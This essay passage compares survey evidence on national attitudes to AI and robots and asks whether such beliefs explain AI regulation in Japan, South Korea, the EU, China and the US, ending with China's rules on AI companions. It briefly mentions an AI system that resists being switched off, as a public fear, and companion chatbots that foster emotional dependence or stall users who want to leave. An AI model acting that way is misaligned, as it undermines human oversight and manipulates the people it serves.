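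Translation may account for part of the gap. Mainland respondents read that "we may lose control" over life, while Taiwanese respondents read that we may face the *risk* of losing control, which is easier to accept. A similar problem affects Germany's low score on unemployment. The German statement was that AI *will* destroy many jobs, while the English one was only that AI is likely to cause widespread job losses.

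Politics may matter more. Chinese officials promote AI as a source of growth, and censors have removed posts about crashes of self-driving cars. Chinese respondents may also have been careful about what they told a pollster. They rated their trust in China to behave responsibly in the world at 6.17 out of 7, whereas Americans rated their trust in the United States at 4.64. The Chinese score could reflect confidence in the country, caution with the pollster, or both.

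Asterisk suggests another reason for doubt. It describes Chinese enthusiasm for AI as real, but notes that many people in China lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s and that their fear can look like optimism to an outsider. A worker who rushes to learn AI tools for fear of being left behind would look enthusiastic in most surveys.

Elite Chinese students were optimistic as well. In April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024, *Survey*) surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, and 80 per cent agreed that AI would do more good than harm. Of the risks listed, surveillance worried them most, followed by misinformation and then existential risk, while the suffering of artificial beings worried them least.

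Outside China, fear of losing control is common. *AI becomes a top global concern*, by Zhang and Johnson, describes a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the British firm Public First. Just over a third ranked AI among their main concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. Loss of human control, unemployment and misuse were among the most common fears, and many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control".

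### Two decades of measuring attitudes to robots

Much of the evidence comparing Japanese and Western attitudes to machines dates from the 2000s, when a "robot" usually meant a toy dog, a small humanoid or a factory arm. It is useful for testing the stereotype about Japan, but is a poor guide to how people feel about AI today.

Their main instrument was the Negative Attitudes towards Robots Scale, which Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues developed in Japan. People rate 14 statements from 1 to 5. The statements cover dealing with a robot in person, the influence of robots on society, and the idea of robots with emotions. Higher scores mean a more negative attitude.

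In *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents*, Diana, Kawahara and colleagues (2022) review conflicting results on attitudes towards robots. In some studies, Japanese participants were warmer towards robots than British or Korean participants. In others, they trusted robots less than Germans did, or worried more than Americans about what robots would do to society. Diana and colleagues cite one study as finding that the Japanese worried more than the Dutch about robots' social impact, and later cite the same study as finding that they worried less.

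Part of the confusion may come from the scale, which includes the statement "I would feel nervous operating a robot in front of other people". Someone who hates making mistakes in public would agree with it even if they liked robots, and would probably feel the same about operating other machines. The scale's three groups of statements measure different things, so a country can score well on one and badly on another. One statement, that robots will dominate society in the future, relates to loss of control, but a country's overall score combines it with answers about nervousness and emotion.

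Exposure is another possible reason why Japanese samples often scored no better than Western ones. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues suggested that people in Japan see so many robots that they know the machines' weaknesses as well as their strengths. Other researchers use the same exposure to explain why the Japanese supposedly love robots. Exposure could have both effects, but then we can't use it to predict which one the next study will find.

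Questionnaires also record only what people are willing to say. Someone unsure how they feel about robots may give the answer they think most people would, and in Japan many have heard that the Japanese love robots. Psychologists therefore also use the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort pictures and words.

In the robot version, participants first practise sorting pictures into robots and humans, then words into good and bad. Next they do both tasks at once with two keys. In one round, robots share a key with bad words and humans share the other with good words. In another round, the pairings are reversed. If someone is faster when robots go with bad words, the test counts this as an implicit preference for humans. The score is roughly

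*D* = (average time with robots and good words together − average time with robots and bad words together) / standard deviation of the person's times

A person who averages 900 milliseconds in the first pairing and 750 in the second, with a standard deviation of 300, scores 0.5. Diana and colleagues counted any score above 0.15 as a preference for humans.

Karl MacDorman and colleagues used this test to compare Japan and the United States. According to a summary by Diana and colleagues, Japanese participants expressed warmer feelings towards robots than Americans did on the questionnaire, but both groups showed a similar preference for humans over robots on the timed test.

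Diana and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared Japanese and Dutch participants. The Japanese participants gave more positive answers about robots, but the researchers found no evidence of a difference in implicit attitudes, and both groups moderately preferred humans. However, the researchers excluded 210 of the 389 Japanese recruits for incomplete data, compared with 60 of the 280 Dutch recruits, so the remaining Japanese participants may have been unusually patient or interested in robots.

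These results are what we would expect if Japanese people had learned to speak well of robots without liking them more. They don't prove it, because the test compares robots with humans, and someone could be very fond of robots and still prefer people. Psychologists also disagree about how well the test predicts behavior.

### Fear of a machine that lacks what the job needs

Few cross-national studies of AI fear measure what people think machines can do. Dong and colleagues did so with 10,000 people, 500 in each of 20 countries. They asked about AI in six occupations: doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists.

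In this model, people compare the psychological traits that a job requires with the traits that AI could have. The further AI falls short, the more they fear it in that job. Suppose people in one country think a care worker needs 90 points of compassion out of 100 and that AI could have 40, which leaves a gap of 50. People in a second country also think AI could have 40 points but consider 60 enough for the job, so their gap is only 20. They should fear an AI carer less, even though they don't think AI could have any more compassion. People in a third country might require 90 points but think AI could have 70. Their gap is also 20, so they should be about as relaxed as people in the second country, but because they think AI could be more compassionate.

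The results supported the preregistered prediction. People were more afraid of AI in an occupation when they saw a larger mismatch, and each country's average answers predicted how fear there varied across the six jobs. Fear of AI judges, for example, depends on what people expect of a judge as well as what they think of AI.

This is the best cross-national evidence that beliefs about machine minds affect fear. It gives techno-animists some support, since a person who thinks a machine could be compassionate should be less afraid of an AI nurse. But the same people rated the traits and reported the fears, so a general dislike of AI could have influenced both. The model also addresses why people fear AI more in some occupations than in others, which is a narrower question than why some countries fear AI more overall.

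More importantly for AI safety, people in this model fear that a machine will be *less* capable than the job demands, whereas people usually fear losing control of a machine because it seems too capable. In the American experiments with the imaginary assistant Corion, people felt more threatened when the machine seemed more independent. Someone who thinks AI is clever and determined might therefore welcome an AI manager but be alarmed by an AI system that resists being switched off. A national average for "fear of AI" combines these two kinds of fear.

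### Letting AI teach the children

Willingness to rely on AI also varies widely between countries, even among people with similar personalities. *Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of 30,994 internet users in 35 countries from summer 2023. On average, 76 per cent would use an AI companion, 61 per cent would discuss a minor mental health problem with a chatbot, 50 per cent would let an AI teach their child, and 45 per cent would accept a diagnosis from an AI doctor.

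The figure for companions is less striking than it looks, because the question described a companion that would "support me in day-to-day tasks", which sounds more like an assistant than a friend. National averages for the AI teacher ranged from 25 to 77 per cent.

Trust in online information was the strongest individual predictor of willingness to use AI. In the model, an estimated 30 per cent of people with low trust (one standard deviation below average) would accept an AI doctor, compared with 55 per cent of people with high trust (one standard deviation above). The paper describes its trust scale inconsistently, at one point stating that higher scores mean less trust, but it interprets the result as showing that trusting people delegate more. People who were more optimistic about their own future were also more willing to use AI, by 5 to 11 percentage points depending on the role. Women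 were less willing than men in all four roles. Loneliness made almost no difference, even to willingness to use AI companions.

Accounting for these individual characteristics reduced the variation between countries by only about 28 per cent. A gap of nearly 30 percentage points remained between the most and least willing countries. Yankouskaya and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that national context has its own influence, but "context" could mean religion, income, government or the quality of local doctors. They did not measure people's beliefs about machine minds, so the remaining gap is not evidence that those beliefs have an effect.

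### Income, trust, familiarity and the media

People in poorer countries are usually more hopeful about AI than people in rich ones. In the Public First poll, Nigerians were the most positive about its effects on society, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. Americans and Canadians were the most negative. The divide already existed in early 2022, before ChatGPT, when the World Economic Forum's *Emerging Economies More Optimistic about Artificial Intelligence, Survey Finds* (2022) reported that 76 per cent of people in China, 73 per cent in Saudi Arabia and 68 per cent in India trusted companies that use AI as much as other companies. In many rich countries, only about a third did. China, Saudi Arabia and India have very different religious histories, but all three are emerging economies.

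Economic expectations may matter more than income. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* reports that excitement about AI seems to go with a favourable economic outlook. A family whose living standards have risen for 20 years has reason to expect the next technology to help as well. South Korea and Israel don't fit a simple rule that richer countries worry more, since both are rich and few people there are mainly concerned about AI. Brazil was among the optimists in the Public First poll, but 48 per cent of Brazilians told Pew that they were mainly concerned.

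Fear of AI also tends to be lower in countries where more people trust their own country to regulate it. Across Pew's 25 countries, the correlation between that trust and the share of people who are mainly concerned about AI is about −0.51. This is statistically significant, but it depends heavily on Greece, where 22 per cent trust their country and 47 per cent are mainly concerned, and on India at the other extreme. Without those two countries, the correlation weakens to about −0.35 and is no longer significant. Japan doesn't fit the pattern, since both trust and concern are below average there.

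In 19 of the 25 countries, people who were mainly excited about AI were more likely than worried people to trust their country to regulate it. Trust may calm people's fears, or people who like AI may think regulators have less to get wrong. Trust also depends partly on support for the party in power. In the United States, 54 per cent of Republicans and Republican leaners trusted the country to regulate AI, compared with 36 per cent of Democrats and Democratic leaners. This gap is hard to attribute to different beliefs about machine minds.

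Within many of the countries Pew surveyed, people who have heard a lot about AI are more likely to be excited about it. Among South Koreans, for example, 39 per cent of those who had heard a lot were mainly excited, compared with 19 per cent of those who had heard a little. But concern tends to be slightly higher in countries where more people have heard a lot about AI (a correlation of about 0.36, just short of significance). Awareness rises steeply with national income, so this may again reflect the gap between rich and poor countries. Many people in poorer countries also have no firm opinion yet.

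Survey results differ even on which countries are familiar with AI. Stanford HAI reports rates of AI use at work above 80 per cent in India, China and Nigeria, but in Pew's survey only 14 per cent of Indians and 17 per cent of Nigerians had heard a lot about AI. The Stanford HAI figures cover workers who use computers, who are probably more enthusiastic about AI than the general population Pew surveyed.

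The media's influence is the hardest to assess, because none of these surveys measured what people had read or watched about AI. The anxious English-speaking countries share newspapers, films and social media, which could spread the same worries among them, but they also share a Christian heritage, high incomes and similar legal systems. English-language media also reach many people in Nigeria and India, yet those countries are less anxious.

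The economic explanation best fits the broad pattern, although it has clear exceptions. Views of machine minds help explain which jobs people fear giving to AI, but nobody has shown that they explain why Americans are more worried than South Koreans. Opinion also changes faster than religious traditions. The share of Britons excited by AI products fell by 8 percentage points between 2025 and 2026. Inherited beliefs might explain why Britons were less excited than Indonesians to begin with, but they are unlikely to have changed enough in a year to explain that fall.

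## Whether attitudes to machines explain how strictly countries regulate AI

South Koreans were the least worried about AI of the 25 countries in Pew's survey, and Americans and Italians the most. Yet South Korea has a binding national AI law and the United States doesn't, which is the opposite of what we would expect if fear of machines led directly to strict laws. Beliefs could still influence law indirectly, in ways that should leave some evidence.

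### Four routes from belief to law

Attitudes to machines would most obviously affect regulation through voters. If politicians regulate AI to win the votes of people who fear machines, public opinion should shift before the law does, and politicians should raise AI in campaigns and cite their constituents in debates. Where people are at ease with machines, polls should show little demand for regulation.

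Officials could also share the beliefs of the people around them. This is harder to detect, because people seldom write down what they take for granted. A civil servant who grew up with friendly robots in popular culture might not think to list loss of control among the risks of AI, and the only evidence in the drafting record would be that omission. But a short deadline, or a ministry whose job is to promote industry, could lead to the same omission.

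Religious and civic bodies leave better records because they usually write to governments under their own names. For example, the Catholic bishops' office in Brussels responded to the EU's 2020 consultation on AI. To show that such a body had influence, researchers would need to find a clause that changed after its submission in the direction it had asked for.

Official rhetoric is the easiest evidence to find but also the weakest, because a minister may cite tradition to justify a decision made for other reasons, much as Japanese roboticists cite animism to set their work apart from foreign competitors. In 2017, the European Parliament opened a resolution on robotics with references to Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion and the Golem of Prague, which fits Kaplan's account of Western fears. But in the same resolution it asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots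 "electronic persons", which fits poorly with those fears. The EU's AI Act of 2024 includes neither the references to these stories nor the legal status.

### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. According to FPF's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, this made Japan the second major economy in the Asia-Pacific region with a comprehensive AI law. The Act's stated purpose is to improve citizens' lives and develop the economy (*Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology*, official English translation, Japanese Law Translation, 2025).

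The Act requires the government to draw up a national AI plan, support research, train specialists and write guidelines in line with international norms. The government can study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, then give companies guidance and advice. Companies must cooperate with the government's measures, but face no penalty if they refuse.

The Act thus continues Japan's reliance on *soft law*, meaning guidelines and voluntary commitments without penalties for breach. The main example is a set of AI guidelines for business that two ministries published in 2024. Ordinary law still applies, and Legal 500's *Japan Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the Civil Code, the Product Liability Act and the Penal Code. Someone injured by a faulty delivery robot could therefore sue its manufacturer, much as they could over any other faulty product.

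Soft law may also work better in Japan than elsewhere. KeAi Publishing's *Why Japan chose to promote AI rather than regulate it* summarises a 2026 review by Shuo Wang and Hiromi Yokoyama, who point to the country's tradition of *administrative guidance*. Government agencies make non-binding recommendations, which companies usually follow to protect their reputation and their relations with ministries. This explanation is also cultural, but it concerns how companies treat officials rather than whether people believe machines have souls.

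### The best case for a Shinto influence

Ichikawa (2025) makes the most careful argument that beliefs about machines shaped Japan's approach. *Norms in New Technological Domains* distinguishes ordinary risks, such as accidents and violations of rights, from the fear that AI will one day match all human abilities and threaten humanity's survival. Any new technology brings ordinary risks, and governments can deal with them as they appear. Only the fear for humanity's survival gives a society a strong reason to restrict AI development before any harm occurs.

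Ichikawa traces Western fear of future AI to the familiar contrast between Christianity and Japan's Shinto, Buddhism and friendly fictional robots. Ichikawa argues that because the Japanese worry less about future AI, hardly anyone in Japan calls for strong rules in advance, so the government can rely on guidelines. Ichikawa calls the absence of this Western fear the main reason for Japan's soft-law approach.

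This explanation is better than the usual techno-animist one because it identifies a particular fear and predicts a particular kind of rule. But Ichikawa also gives two non-religious reasons. Precautionary rules are hard to enact in the Japanese legal system, and rigid statutes would slow the innovation the government wants. Either could have led to soft law without any influence from Shinto.

Ichikawa also compared how much space governments gave to AI governance in their strategies. Governance took up 65 per cent of the sentences in the European Commission's 2020 white paper, 26 per cent of those on an American government website in 2022, 24 per cent of those in Britain's 2021 strategy and 2.5 per cent of those in Japan's 2022 strategy.

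However, the Commission wrote its white paper largely to propose regulation, while Japan's strategy was about putting AI to use. The comparison also leaves out the ethical principles and governance guidelines that Japanese ministries had published separately. Nor do the figures follow a clear East-West divide. Britain is about 22 percentage points from Japan but 41 from the EU, even though it shares a Christian heritage with the EU.

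Few other studies connect national culture to the text of AI policies. In 2020, Stephen Cory Robinson examined whether Nordic governments' AI strategies included trust, transparency and openness, which are often described as Nordic values, and found that they did. But governments almost everywhere promise trustworthy and transparent AI, so a study of the Nordic countries alone can't show that these promises are distinctively Nordic. A better study would have coders score many countries' laws for binding duties without knowing which country each law came from. It would then check whether earlier surveys of beliefs about machines predicted the scores after accounting for income, industry and legal tradition.

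### The reasons Japanese policymakers gave

Japanese officials had evidence that the public wanted stricter rules. In their *Interim Report (Tentative)* (2024), the government's advisers on the AI Strategic Council and AI Institutional Study Group cited a survey in which 77 per cent of respondents said AI needed regulation and only 13 per cent thought they could use it safely under existing rules. MLex's *Japan takes steps to regulate AI amid growing public concerns, global trends* (2025) reported that people were also increasingly worried about AI-enabled fraud.

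Ichikawa could fairly reply that these respondents were worried about crime and unreliable or opaque systems, not humanity's survival, so their answers don't contradict the claim about long-term fears. But if public attitudes drove the law, it is hard to see why the act has no penalties when such a large majority wanted regulation.

Officials kept returning to the concern that Japan was using too little AI. The OECD's summary of the Act lists delays in developing and using AI among the reasons for it, along with public concern about risks. Yokoyama argues that not using AI was a more urgent problem for Japan than the risks of using it. Farms, nursing homes, building sites, shops and delivery companies are short of workers, and many of the engineers who maintain the country's ageing computer systems are about to retire.

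Officials also had industrial reasons. In Tsuruoka (2025), *日本のAI産業競争力確保とAIセーフティ* ("Securing Japan's AI competitiveness and AI safety"), an economy ministry official writes that Japan spent 6.7 trillion yen more on foreign digital services in 2024 than it earned from its own, and warns that this "digital deficit" could grow if Japan depends entirely on foreign AI. According to Cabinet Office minutes from February 2025, the digital minister told advisers that Japan aimed to become the most AI-friendly country in the world.

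Existing law gave the advisers another reason for restraint. They assumed that ministries were already dealing with many AI risks through laws on subjects such as privacy and copyright, and asked what was missing. CSIS's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation* contrasts the cautious interim report they published in February 2025 with the more ambitious plans of early 2024. In February 2024, a team from the ruling Liberal Democratic Party had proposed requiring developers of advanced AI to notify the government and report to it. Ichikawa suggests the team mainly wanted to avoid criticism for having no law if advanced AI caused trouble abroad. American politics and the international mood on AI regulation changed in those twelve months, but Japanese religion can hardly have done so.

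Officials may still have been at ease with machines without saying so, but there is no sign of this in the Act. It contains no reference to spirits, companionship or robots, and it defines AI by its function, as technology that substitutes for human cognition, inference and judgment.

The advisers came mostly from universities, law firms and companies. The minutes of their December 2024 meeting list a computer scientist as chair, along with the head of Sony's research company, the president of a cloud computing company, several lawyers and a consumer advocate. When the government asked for comments on the draft report, it received 4,557 in about four weeks. The secretariat's summary attributes 93 per cent of them to individuals and the rest to 38 companies and organisations, including trade bodies for electronics, newspapers, recorded music and anime. These groups have interests in AI that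 don't depend on their views of machine minds.

### Caution as a Japanese trait

Some people who explain Japan's AI policy by culture emphasize caution rather than comfort with machines. Watanabe's *AIの現状と課題* ("The current state of AI and its challenges", 2025) lists Japanese cautiousness as one reason the country fell behind in developing AI, and fear of malfunctions as one reason it was slow to use it. In the Japan Today article *Japan becomes a testing ground for AI employees*, Douglas Watt, a business strategist in Tokyo, said the main obstacle to AI workers was a risk-averse culture.

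Wang and Yokoyama's surveys had similar results. Japanese respondents scored among the highest on tests of AI knowledge but had the least confidence in their own understanding. They were also more reluctant to trust AI than to accept it.

If culture contributed to the Act, it may have been because people were wary of AI. The government promoted the technology partly because companies and citizens were slow to adopt it. A country whose people already welcomed machines as companions would have had less need for a law to encourage their use.

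### Penalties after eighteen months

Japan is preparing binding rules for the most capable AI systems. In November 2026, a government working group published an outline for amending the Act, described in Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026). Providers would have to take safety measures and report serious harm. The government could demand information, recommend changes and issue orders. The rules would cover foreign companies whose AI is used to a certain extent in Japan.

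A company would be penalized for failing to make a required report or obey an order, but not simply for neglecting safety. The working group still considers it inappropriate to regulate the development and use of AI in general.

Its reasons were practical. It cited growing concern since the start of 2026 about cyberattacks, unexpected AI behavior, and terrorism with chemical, biological or nuclear materials. It also cited binding rules in California and the EU, and some companies' refusal to cooperate when the government investigated under the existing Act. Those refusals suggest that administrative guidance works less well when companies have no long relationship with Japanese ministries. Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) reports that officials apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind for the new duties.

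Companies are more visible in this drafting record than religion is. The working group heard from six companies. Anthropic's Japanese branch supported binding rules for the most advanced developers, while Google asked the government not to impose duties that apply before release. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, wanted trade secrets protected and foreign competitors covered, and the outline provides for both.

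According to a Kyodo report that Sina reposted in November 2026, the amendment is meant to counter threats that include AI getting out of control. This fits poorly with Ichikawa's explanation, because it is close to the fear that Japan supposedly lacks. The government has not yet submitted the bill to parliament, so the Act of 2025 remains in force without penalties.

Ziegler (2026), in *Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz*, reports that the Japanese government also plans to review more than 16,000 laws and regulations to make room for AI. General comfort or discomfort with machines can't explain why a government would tighten some rules and relax others in the same month. The likely reason is that the most capable systems pose security risks that an AI tool for processing paperwork does not.

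### Who pays for the earphones?

A Japanese panel on AI and legal responsibility offers a more direct test because it must decide how the law should classify AI agents. The panel has 12 experts and first met on 24 November 2026. Jiji Press's *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability* (2026) says the panel hopes to report as early as June 2027.

Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AIが予算超えの注文をしたら誰の責任か* (2026) describes one of the panel's examples, in which a person called C tells a shopping agent to buy earphones for no more than 20,000 yen. The agent orders a 50,000-yen product, and the shop accepts. The panel has to work out whether the sale is valid and, if so, who bears the loss.

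If C had sent a human assistant, the Civil Code would bind C to what the assistant agreed within C's instructions. It might also bind C if the assistant exceeded them, provided the shop had good reason to believe the assistant was authorised. But AI cannot hold rights or duties under Japanese law, so these rules don't apply to it directly. The panel's papers instead discuss the duties of the developer, the provider and the user. They start from the principle that humans bear final responsibility, and the aim is to avoid a "vacuum of responsibility" in which nobody does.

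The panel starts from human responsibility and no legal personhood for AI. This is closer to what would be expected from Islamic and Catholic teaching on the soul than from a belief that machines are companions with souls. Officials who held that belief might have been tempted to treat the agent as a participant in its own right. Although a robot seal in Japan has its own family registry, a shopping agent there cannot owe money.

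The panel is also considering which work the law should reserve for qualified people. Under a draft principle, the government would normally use AI wherever tests confirm that it is at least as accurate and safe as a person. The principle bases the choice between a human and a machine on performance. People who don't want to use AI would still be entitled to the services they need.

### South Korea's binding law

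South Korea shares many of the traits that are supposed to shape Japan's attitudes to machines. It has a Buddhist and Confucian heritage, an ageing population and a large electronics industry. Its people also have at least as much exposure to robots. According to the International Federation of Robotics, South Korea had 1,012 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2023, and Japan had 419.

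But South Korea chose binding rules first. Its National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with generative AI or with "high-impact" AI, such as systems used in medicine, hiring or lending. Providers of high-impact AI must manage its risks and arrange human oversight. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life.

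The law is binding but mild. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly 20,000 dollars, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. Civic groups had asked for bans on some uses, as in the EU, but didn't get them. Much of the Act aims to promote the industry.

South Korea's AI law is stricter than Japan's, but fear of machines stemming from Christianity does not explain the difference. More than a quarter of South Koreans are Christian, compared with about one per cent of Japanese people, yet South Koreans are less worried about AI than the Japanese.

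The rival explanations also don't easily explain why Japan and Korea differ. Both governments want to catch up with American AI companies, and both face a shortage of workers, so if economic interest determined the rules, they would be light in both countries. Korea's small fines and long grace period do fit that explanation. Perhaps the difference is smaller than it looks, particularly if Japan passes its amendment.

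### Five governments compared

In the table, "culture" means the theory that animist traditions lead to comfort with machines and light regulation, while Christian anthropocentrism leads to fear of machines and strict regulation.

| Government | What culture predicts | What the rivals predict | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Light rules | Light rules while adoption is slow, with exceptions for security risks | Promotion Act of 2025 without penalties; amendment with penalties in preparation |
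| South Korea | Light rules | Light rules to help its industry catch up | Binding AI Basic Act since January 2026, with small fines and a grace period |
| European Union | Strict rules | Strict rules modelled on product-safety law, relaxed when competitiveness becomes a worry | AI Act in force since August 2024; bans and duties for general-purpose models already apply |
| China | Light rules | Strict control of public content, as on the rest of its internet, with room for industry | Binding rules for public generative AI services since August 2023 |
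| United States | Strict rules | Light rules, because of its large AI industry and rivalry with China | No major federal law on frontier AI; some states have their own |

The cultural account correctly predicts how strictly the EU and, for now, Japan regulate AI, but it is wrong about South Korea, China and the United States. Tossing a coin to choose between "light" and "strict" would get an average of 2.5 out of five right.

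The rival explanations fit countries' regulations better, but the comparison favors them because there are several, and anyone working out their predictions today already knows what each government did. A fairer test would be to write down each explanation's predictions now for countries that have yet to legislate.

The EU has the strictest law of the five, and its design draws heavily on earlier European rules for products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. Providers of high-risk AI systems have to keep technical documents, assess the systems before sale and monitor them afterwards. For general-purpose models, the law presumes a "systemic risk" when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, the maximum fine for breaking the rules on these models is 3 per cent of worldwide sales or 15 million euros.

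Italians are much more worried about AI than Germans, but both live under the EU's AI Act. In September 2025, Italy became the first EU country to add a comprehensive AI law of its own, which gives some support to the idea that worried voters lead to stricter regulation. Two months later, though, the European Commission proposed postponing many of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which were due to start in August 2026. European fears about AI had not subsided, but the Commission wanted to reduce the burden on companies.

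China requires providers of generative AI for the public to uphold "core socialist values". Providers whose services could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Chinese regulators had long applied similar requirements to online platforms. The generative AI rules exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public, which suggests that regulators cared more about what citizens read than about the nature of the machine. China has also drafted rules for AI companions, mainly out of concern about emotional attachment.

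### Why worried Americans have no federal law

The United States is the best place to test whether voters' attitudes affect AI regulation, because it has frequent elections and a worried public. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64 per cent of adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8 per cent said too slowly. Yet by early December 2026 Congress had passed no major law on frontier AI, the most capable systems, although Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three serious proposals for one.

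US federal AI policy has changed with the party in power. In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, too soon for a change in American beliefs about machine minds to explain the reversal.

Several things could explain why public worry hasn't produced a law. Someone can think AI is moving too fast but vote on taxes or immigration. People who agree on the problem may disagree about the remedy, and in the Corion experiments, making AI seem more harmful didn't increase Americans' support for bans. A bill also usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, so a minority can block it. And AI companies have more money and lobbyists than worried citizens do.

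Voters may have had more success in preventing laws they disliked. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That left states free to regulate AI, and according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, California and other states have done so, with rules for models above 10²⁶ operations and penalties of up to a million dollars. California's rules are also a problem for the economic explanation, because no other state has as many AI companies to lose.

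Voters' views could also take time to affect the law. If Congress passed one of the three bills in 2027, the 2026 polls would look like an early sign of it. Even then, the law wouldn't be evidence that beliefs about machine minds mattered, because AP-NORC asked about the speed of AI development, and Americans could want AI to slow down because of jobs, scams or electricity bills.

### Human-centric AI, harmony and ubuntu

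Cultural language is easiest to find in national AI principles. We can test whether it matters by asking whether removing it would change anyone's legal duties.

Japan's government published its *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* in 2019. Ichikawa thinks "human-centric" there has the distinctive meaning that people should neither misuse machines nor depend on them too much. The comparable European principle emphasises human oversight of machines. This could be a real difference in outlook, with the Japanese more worried about human weakness and the Europeans more worried about machines.

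Japan's 2019 principles made little difference to its law, however. They aren't binding, although Legal 500 notes that the business guidelines cite them. The word "human-centric" doesn't appear in Japan's AI Promotion Act but does appear in the first article of the EU's AI Act, so it is used alongside both soft and strict regulation. It is also a strange choice for a country that supposedly sees no sharp line between humans and machines. The ruling party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) also has a section on moving from what AI can do to what only humans can do.

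African governments and advisers have cited ubuntu in AI strategies, usually to stress community and shared benefit. These strategies are plans that don't legally bind companies. The African Union's 2024 continental AI strategy doesn't bind its member states either. A clause based on ubuntu would change companies' obligations if, for example, it required them to consult a community before using AI to allocate that community's water or land. Duties of that kind would be better evidence of an African influence on AI law than mentions of ubuntu.

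The Chinese idea of harmony comes closer to having legal force. In 2019, a government committee put "harmony and friendliness" first in a list of eight principles for AI, and said AI should promote harmony between humans and machines. Those principles are voluntary, but harmony is also one of the twelve core socialist values, which the law requires providers of public generative AI to uphold. In practice, this duty governs what a chatbot may say about politics and society, and is unrelated to whether the chatbot has a mind.

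Human oversight is the clearest case of an ethical principle that became an enforceable duty. The EU's advisers included it in their 2019 ethics guidelines, and the AI Act requires that people be able to supervise and stop high-risk systems. South Korea's law also requires human oversight of high-impact AI, and Chinese ethical norms from 2021 state that people have the right to shut an AI system down at any time. The EU, South Korea and China have very different religious histories, so the EU's requirement need not reflect a Christian or humanist view of machines.

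## Laws on AI companions and AI personhood

If beliefs about machine minds affect any laws, they should affect those on AI companions and on *legal personhood*, the status of holding rights or duties in law. Lawmakers can set safety tests for a hiring program without having an opinion on whether it has a mind, but that is harder when they regulate chatbots that people fall in love with or decide whether an AI system can own property.

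### China's rules on companions

On 10 April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued the Interim Measures on anthropomorphic AI interaction services, which took effect on 15 July. They apply to AI that imitates a person's character, way of thinking and communication style and offers the public continuing emotional interaction, such as comfort or companionship. Customer service bots, work assistants and educational tools are exempt if they don't offer such interaction.

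Providers must make clear to every user that they are dealing with an AI service, not a human. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction, the provider must use a pop-up or similar notice to repeat that the conversation comes from AI. After every two hours of continuous use, the provider must also send a message reminding the user to watch the time.

Providers also may not pander to users in ways that make them emotionally dependent and damage their real relationships. They may not make replacing social contact a goal of the service, and their chatbots may not stall users who want to leave. When a user is clearly at risk of suicide, the provider must step in and notify a guardian or emergency contact.

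The strictest rules protect minors, who are not allowed virtual partners or relatives. Children under 14 need a parent's consent for any other companion service. Providers have to identify minors and switch them to a special mode with time limits and regular reminders of reality. In this mode, parents can block particular characters and limit spending.

The highest fine under China's rules for AI companions is 200,000 yuan (about 30,000 dollars), and it applies only when a violation has harmed someone's life or health, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). That is very little for a large technology company, but regulators can also order a service to close.

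The largest companies shut down custom personas without waiting for an order. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* reports that Doubao and Qwen, which had about 345 million and 166 million monthly users in March 2026, did so around the day the rules took effect, after giving users about ten days' notice. Some users mourned personas they had modelled on dead relatives, while some parents were relieved. ByteDance, which owns Doubao, directed users to its persona app, Maoxiang, so some of them probably continued their attachments there.

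### What the notice leaves open

Providers in China do not have to tell users that AI lacks consciousness. None of the 32 articles in the full Japanese translation by City-Yuwa, a Tokyo law firm (2026), contains such a duty or mentions machine consciousness. The required notice is about who or what is producing the messages, so a user who believes that a chatbot has a soul could agree with all of it.

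The Measures describe companions as imitating a human personality, but this wording doesn't settle whether companions have minds. It suggests that the personality isn't real, yet a parrot imitates human speech and still has a mind of its own.

Regulators seem to have had little interest in the question. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) quotes an official who gave the aims as sound development and regulated use of the technology. The Measures restrict only harms to users or to the state. They require providers to warn users before closing a service, but no article protects the companion itself, even from deletion.

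### Strict limits where people accept companions

China limits emotional attachment to machines more tightly than any American state does, contrary to the techno-animist view, which implies that East Asia would have light rules on AI companions.

Defenders of the theory can reasonably reply that a country needs to limit companions only if people want them. China's government did encourage people to want them. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* ("Precise regulation of anthropomorphic AI interaction services"), by Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026), cites a 2017 national plan that called for assistants capable of emotional interaction and a 2025 State Council document that called for faster development of companion apps. The Measures themselves encourage providers to offer companions for old people and to expand into childcare. In the Canadian researchers' three-country study, Chinese participants approved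 of a friendship with a chatbot about as much as one with a human.

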